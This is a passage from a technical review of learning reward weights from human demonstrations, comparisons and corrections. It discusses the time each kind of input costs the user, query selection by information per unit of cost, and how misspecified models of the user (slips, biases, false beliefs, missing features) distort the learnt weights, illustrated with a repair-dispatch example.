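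The effort of giving a demonstration depends heavily on the equipment. *DexDirect* (2026) compared moving a robot arm by hand with two remote-control systems. Moving the arm by hand scored 2.01 for overall workload, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for the remote-control systems. Operators had to push the arm around, but they did not have to translate their own movements into the robot's. But *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024) found moving the robot by hand more demanding than showing the motion with a virtual marker.

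Workload also depends on the task. Users of a remote-control system in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) rated the total workload of tower stacking at 76.9, compared with 53.9 for searching for objects and 51.5 for laying out laundry. A designer therefore can't apply the workload of a demonstration in one study to another.

These ratings cannot be used directly in the break-even rule either. They describe how demanding a session felt, so a session of ten answers and one of a hundred could receive the same score. Time is easier to use because it can be added up across answers, though it misses some of what people find tiring.

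### Waiting for the next query

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports simulations in which five demonstrations brought the learner about as close to the true reward as one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Since the 15 comparisons replaced four demonstrations, they took less effort if one demonstration required more effort than 3.75 comparisons.

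This rate depends on the task, the learner and which comparisons the program selects. In the household-robot study by Hwang and colleagues, one demonstration gave better weights than 50 ordinary comparisons.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) had real users try both methods and found no significant evidence that comparisons were easier. Users waited about 45 seconds for the program to produce each query, far longer than the few seconds people needed to judge Christiano and colleagues' clips. Over 15 queries, the waiting adds up to more than 11 minutes.

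Some of the queries were also hard to understand. A program that selects queries only by how much information they would provide may offer two trajectories that seem equally good or equally bad to the user, who then struggles to choose. The researchers therefore had the program also account for how easy each query would be to answer.

### Letting the program choose the kind of input

A robot can take these costs into account when it chooses which kind of input to request. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets a robot ask for a demonstration, a corrected version of its whole trajectory, a choice between two trajectories, or a yes-or-no judgement of one. For each kind of input, the robot finds the query with the highest expected information gain about the reward weights, divides that gain by the logarithm of the input's cost, and picks the kind with the highest score.

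Fitzgerald and colleagues used example costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice and 5 for a yes-or-no answer, but did not measure the actual costs. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward.

When the robot ignored the costs, it began with a demonstration in the three of the four test problems that allowed one, then mostly asked the user to choose between trajectories. When it considered the costs, it asked more yes-or-no questions. On average across the problems, it learnt more for the same assumed cost than robots that used only one kind of input. Being able to switch between kinds of input was especially useful when every query began from the same state, because a second demonstration would have been almost identical to the first.

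The logarithm weakens the effect of the costs. A demonstration costs twice as much as a choice, but the logarithm of its cost is only 1.3 times as large. If a demonstration gave 1.5 times as much information as a choice, the program would ask for a demonstration, even though two choices at the same total cost might give more. The result also depends on the units. Dividing all the costs by 5 would leave their ratios unchanged, but a yes-or-no answer would then cost 1, and the program would have to divide by zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

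*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing expected information by expected time in seconds. Its program learns to tell positive words from negative ones using a weighted sum of 301 numbers. It can prompt a person to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

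They timed 83 people picking words and 63 ranking them, all paid and recruited online. They then simulated the learning using existing human ratings of the words. The totals below are the typical time per answer multiplied by the number of answers the program needed to reach 75% accuracy.

| What the person does | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
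| Picks one of four words and labels it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Ranks four words | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needs the fewest answers but not the least time. The learner gets as much from one ranking as from 2.45 picks, but a ranking takes the user 2.65 times as long as a pick, so ranking is slightly slower overall. The difference is small enough that the order is uncertain, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' own estimates suggest that ranking yields more information per second than picking from lists of the same length. Both methods are much faster than labelling.

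Picking from a list of ten words also taught the program more per answer than picking from three, but less per minute. But for ranking, ten words gave the most information per second of any length the researchers considered. When they assumed different response times, the best query became a choice between two words, so a designer needs timings from the actual interface.

The program was learning weights in a weighted sum, as in the repair problem, but it had 301 weights instead of five, so the number of answers would be very different for a dispatcher. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) selects questions about uncertain images by the same ratio of expected information to cost, which suggests that the approach applies to more than one kind of task.

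### Watching and interrupting

Unlike answering queries, giving corrections requires the user to notice when one is needed. Cai and colleagues describe constant monitoring as a significant mental burden. In their driving study, corrections took up only about 5 minutes of a 12-minute session.

Recent methods reduce the number of corrections. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a real robot arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. A person could take over at any time with a hand-held controller. The program treats each takeover as evidence that the person's action was better than the robot's, and relies on that evidence less once the robot's actions seem as good.

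People had to intervene less as training went on, and by the end the robot needed less help than with most of the alternatives. After training, it succeeded without help in 100%, 70% and 68% of attempts at the three tasks, compared with 100%, 46% and 66% for the best results from five other methods. The robot learnt how to act but not how to weigh objectives, so the study is only indirect evidence about learning reward weights.

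Mo and colleagues measured how often people intervened, but not how many minutes they spent supervising or how demanding they found it. Fewer takeovers save the user some work with the controller, but they reduce watching time only if the user can safely look away. Somebody also had to provide the small set of successful demonstrations that the robot started with.

In another of their tests, people gave less precise help. They only moved the arm away from danger, which is presumably easier than moving it close to the right path. Success at moving the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%. With an alternative method that imitates people's corrections more directly, it fell from 66% to 30%. Easier corrections can therefore teach the program less, and how much less depends on how the program interprets them.

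If a dispatcher already has to approve every assignment, learning from their objections adds no monitoring, but extra queries interrupt their work. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a robot that asked questions at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited them. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, a study with 26 people, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) found that a hybrid strategy offered a good compromise between how well the robot learnt and the teacher's workload.

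The repair system could hold its queries until a quiet moment, but the dispatcher would then have to reread the reports to answer a query about an assignment from two hours earlier, which would take 25 seconds instead of 5.

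## When the user's action does not reflect different weights

Suppose the customer at site 1 has just phoned to say that the heating seems to be working again. The dispatcher gives both sites the same weights as the system does, but now thinks that site 1 probably no longer needs a repair, and so proposes moving worker 1 from site 1 to site 2. The system wrongly replies that the dispatcher seems to give site 1 less weight than it does.

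These explanations cannot be told apart from the proposal alone. In the invented two-site example, suppose the system estimates a 90% chance of a fault at site 1. If the phone call is as reliable as one of the "ok" reports, it lowers the dispatcher's estimate to 56%. If all the penalties at site 1 come from this fault, the dispatcher expects penalties there to be 62.5% of what the system expects. This changes the dispatcher's Q-values exactly as multiplying site 1's weight by 0.625 would. With equal weights, the dispatcher values splitting the workers at about −128 and sending both to site 1 at about −131, so they propose the split. The smallest-change method would give site 1 a weight of 0.667, when the true weight is 1.

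Kraske and colleagues assume that the user understands the features and differs from the system only in the weights. At least six other causes could produce the same proposal.

| Cause | How it could lead to the split | Do more steps help? |
|---|---|---|
| A different belief about the present state | The dispatcher thinks site 1 is already working | Yes, if new reports change the dispatcher's mind |
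| A different model of what actions do | They think worker 2 never fails, so worker 1 would add nothing at site 1 | Only if the learner considers this explanation |
| A shorter planning horizon | A penalty is due at site 2 next round and at site 1 the round after | Partly, because they turn to site 1 a round later |
| A slip | They click on the wrong site | Yes, random slips average out |
| A feature the system lacks | They promised the customer at site 2 a visit | Yes, if the later choices fit no set of weights |
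| A mistake by the planner | The split is better even under the system's weights | No, if the same planner scores every step |

A planning mistake is a real possibility in the repair example, because Kraske and colleagues used an approximate planner. It is the easiest cause to check. Before inferring anything about the user, the system can recompute both Q-values under its own weights with more scenarios. If the user's action then has the higher Q-value, different weights are not needed to explain the user's choice.

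### Slips and overconfidence

The Boltzmann formula allows for slips, but how much one slip distorts the learner's estimate depends on the β it assumes. Suppose the dispatcher's true weights are (1, 1) and they propose the split by accident. The learner starts with the three candidate weightings from earlier, (1, 1), (0.64, 1) and (0.2, 1), each with a probability of 33%. The dispatcher then faces the same choice repeatedly and correctly sends both workers to site 1 each time.

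| β the learner assumes | Probability of the true weights after the slip | Correct choices needed to make them the most probable again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 3 |
| 1 | less than 1 in 100 billion | 12 |

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated gridworlds, where assuming a β that was too high did much more harm than assuming one that was too low. They also proved three results that help to explain it. If the user never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the learner assumes. A higher β makes the learner more confident. If the user does make a mistake, the probability of the mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

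Guessing a low β slows learning. If the dispatcher had weights of (0.2, 1) and proposed the split deliberately, a learner with β = 0.01 would raise the probability of those weights only from 33% to 40%, while a learner with β = 0.1 would raise it to 61%.

The right β also differs between kinds of input. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give demonstrations and comparisons in a gridworld where the controls for demonstrations were slippery. For demonstrations, fitting β gave better results than using a default of 1. Fitting it made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulation, demonstrations provided more information than comparisons when users were reliable, but less when they were unreliable. A designer therefore can't assume that longer behaviour is more informative without knowing how well people can produce it.

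### Errors that repeat

More data corrects random slips but can reinforce a systematic error. Suppose the dispatcher gives the two sites equal weight but wrongly thinks site 1 is almost certainly working, so they expect only a fifth of the penalties there. They then act exactly like someone with weights of (0.2, 1). With β = 0.1, the learner gives those weights a probability of 61% after the dispatcher splits the workers, and 77% after they next favour site 2. If the dispatcher makes the same misjudgement on another day and repeats both actions, the probability of those weights rises to 93%, and the probability of the true weights falls to about 1 in 10,000.

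In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β improved the learnt reward when users were short-sighted, but not when they were over-optimistic about chance events. The β that best described an optimistic user under one reward was often wrong under another. When users were extremely optimistic, the Boltzmann formula did not fit their behaviour well under any reward.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated users with several such biases. When the learner treated a biased user as merely noisy, its estimates could be worse than its initial probabilities.

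However, a learner that knew the user's bias often learnt more than it could have from a perfect user. In Chan, Critch and Dragan's driving example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they value speed, but a short-sighted driver who values speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. In small random problems, this advantage grew as trajectories lengthened from 3 steps to 30, so longer behaviour is especially useful when the learner has the right model of the user. They also found evidence that identifying the type of bias, even without its exact strength, was better than treating the user as noisy.

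### How accurate the model of the user has to be

No model of a user is perfect. Skalse and Abate studied how much small errors in the model matter when data is unlimited. They found that a learner assuming perfect choices is very sensitive to errors in that assumption, while one using the Boltzmann formula can tolerate moderate errors. But none of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this result to arbitrarily small errors in either.

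Suppose a reward includes a bonus of 9 for entering a state and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.9 cannot rule them out. If the correct factor is 0.99, the discounted penalty is 9.9, which outweighs the bonus by 0.9, and a system that plans with this reward will needlessly avoid the state. Because the bonus and penalty could be any size, even a tiny error in the discount factor can change the best plan.

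The result for actions has a similar explanation. A reward may include bonuses and penalties that average to zero over an action's possible outcomes, but the average is no longer zero if the learner has the probabilities wrong. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both results are likely to apply to most models of behaviour.

These proofs concern rewards that can take any form, so they don't apply directly to the repair problem, where the reward depends on a short list of features. A wrong discount factor could still shift the estimated weights, because it changes how much a penalty three rounds away counts relative to current wages.

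Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a user who differs slightly from the learner's model can still cause the learner to infer a very wrong reward. But their proof constructs a user whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice.

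Under an extra condition, they prove that the expected error is limited:

E[‖w_learnt − w_true‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(user, model)].

The KL term measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the user's real ones, averaged over the situations the user encounters. The constant c is larger when the fit worsens faster as the weights move away from their best values. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. In gridworlds and a simulated lunar lander, with simulated biases and data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

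The condition is roughly that if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The earlier side-track example breaks it, because the turn suits people who hardly mind mud and people who mind it a lot, but not those in between. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would be enough to identify a single best set of weights if the model were right, but one proposed action is rarely enough.

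### Reasons the features cannot express

If a dispatcher sends worker 1 to site 2 because of a promise to the customer, none of the system's weights represents that reason. This differs from the case where the user overlooks a feature the system has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect missing features. The robot estimates β together with the weights. If the best β is low for every set of weights, the user's behaviour looks random under all of them, which suggests that a feature is missing.

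In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot inferred that all weights were about equally likely and estimated a low β.

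When the starting position changed, some demonstrations that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot could wrongly become confident that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced this confidence because other people's routes passed closer to the laptop. The extra demonstrations helped because they varied, whereas 12 copies of the same misleading route would have made the robot more certain.

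For pushes on the arm, the robot compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and someone pushes sideways to straighten the cup. The push may also lower the arm slightly, but a much smaller push straight down would have done the same. The estimated β is therefore low, and the robot barely changes its weights.

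In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that either had or lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed β. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. Ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. Participants noticed less unwanted learning from the robot that estimated β, but didn't feel that it understood them better.

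The test needs more than one action from a dispatcher. If some set of weights makes the proposed action the best one, a very high β fits the proposal perfectly, so that proposal gives no sign of a missing feature. Comparing effort doesn't help either, because choosing site 2 takes no more effort than choosing site 1. A series of proposals that no single set of weights can explain would suggest that a feature is missing.

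### Mistaking means for ends

A learner can also misread choices that contain no mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. They may enjoy vegetables, or they may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. In the first case, an assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second, it should look for healthier ice cream.

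They show how serious the confusion can be with a problem that has three states:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- **The stepping stone** comes next and has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on.
- **The goal** has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state.

The best policy always tries to move on. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, it earns an average of 1.12 per step.

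Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state. They sensibly prefer the step with better long-term prospects, but the learner assumes they are judging immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learnt reward equals each state's long-term value plus a constant. In this example, the learnt reward is 16.8 higher at the stepping stone than in the common state, and 18.9 higher at the goal. A system that maximises the learnt reward stays at the stepping stone forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

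The proof covers only comparisons of single steps. For longer trajectories, Marklund and colleagues assume that people add the rewards along the way to the long-term value of the final state. They state, without a separate proof, that the learner would recover a mixture of reward and value and that severe misalignment would follow. Another of their theorems shows that even a small share of value is enough to cause severe misalignment if M is large and ε is small. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the share has to be about 13%. Longer trajectories may therefore reduce the problem, but whether they reduce it enough depends on the task.

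The three-state problem is artificial, but Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from earlier experiments with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and a system trained on a learnt reward stayed on the top rung.

Scoring proposed actions by their Q-values avoids this error because the learner then models the user as considering later rewards, but the choice of features still matters. If the repair system had a feature for the number of workers at site 1, it could learn to reward sending workers there even when nothing needed repair. Late-repair penalties are safer because they measure what the dispatcher is trying to avoid.

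### Correcting the wrong moment

All the methods that compare the user's action with the system's assume that the user disagrees with the current choice. But in *Q-OIL*, people tended to take over after progress had stalled, so the action that caused the problem may have come several steps earlier.

To test this, the study compared models for predicting interventions in held-out data. A model based on recent progress identified 61% of the interventions, while one based on how bad the robot's current action was identified 45%. Only 18% and 11% of their predictions, respectively, were correct. The protocol had participants intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain the result.

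When people took over from the robot, their actions took 3.16 times as long to reach the goal as the best available actions, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over. A learner that uses the same β for corrections and demonstrations would therefore overestimate how reliable the corrections are.

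A dispatcher may likewise object at step 5 because the fault at site 2 has gone unrepaired since step 3. The dispatcher would most like to change an earlier assignment, and by step 5 the two options may be almost equally good. Only the steps before the objection might reveal this. Delayed objections also make earlier approvals weaker evidence, because the dispatcher may have approved an assignment before noticing it was a mistake.

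### Asking what the user meant

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user. Kraske and colleagues' message identifies the objective that the user seems to value differently, so a dispatcher who thinks site 1 is already working can say so. They also suggest collecting feedback on whether the information was useful, but this is weaker than confirming that the weights differ, because a dispatcher may find a reminder about site 1's penalty useful even if their weights never differed.

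The system would do better to ask about other explanations, for example "Do you think site 1 still has a fault?" The dispatcher can answer in seconds, and the answer distinguishes a difference in belief from a difference in preference, which the proposal could not do. The system could also ask where the workers should go if both sites definitely had faults. If the dispatcher would then send both workers to site 1, they probably don't value site 1 less than the system does.

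Bobu and colleagues recommend that a robot working alongside someone stop and ask for clarification when no set of weights explains the person's input. They suggest ignoring such input when the robot does a task on its own and the person only steps in occasionally. Neither Bobu and colleagues nor Kraske and colleagues test whether people can correctly explain why they disagreed.

### Inferring beliefs and weights together

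A learner can also estimate the user's beliefs along with the weights. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people choosing where to eat. In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. If they thought the noodle shop was open, the route suggests that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence about whether they like noodles, and they may have taken it to avoid the temptation of a donut shop. The main explanations that volunteers gave for the route matched the learner's.

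In another test, someone visited the donut shop twice and the cafe once. A model that ignored temptation inferred that they preferred donuts. The model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 volunteers agreed. Both figures are close to even, so the three visits left the person's preference largely uncertain. The study compared the model with human judgement but didn't test it on people whose true preferences were known.

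Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied users with a wrong idea of what their actions do. Estimating that idea from their behaviour made it easier to infer what they wanted, in simulation and in a study with 12 participants. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, gave one member of each three-player rescue team in Minecraft a key to the room markers that differed from their teammates'. Their program identified false beliefs from what the players saw and did, significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers.

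A repair system can record which fault reports the dispatcher has seen and estimate what they should believe, but it would have no record of the customer's phone call. Adding beliefs to the model also gives the learner more unknowns to estimate. In the opening example, the dispatcher's weight on site 1 and their estimate of the fault there affect the choice only through their product, so the learner cannot separate the two, however many choices it observes under the same belief. It needs choices made after the dispatcher's belief has changed, or an answer about the belief itself.
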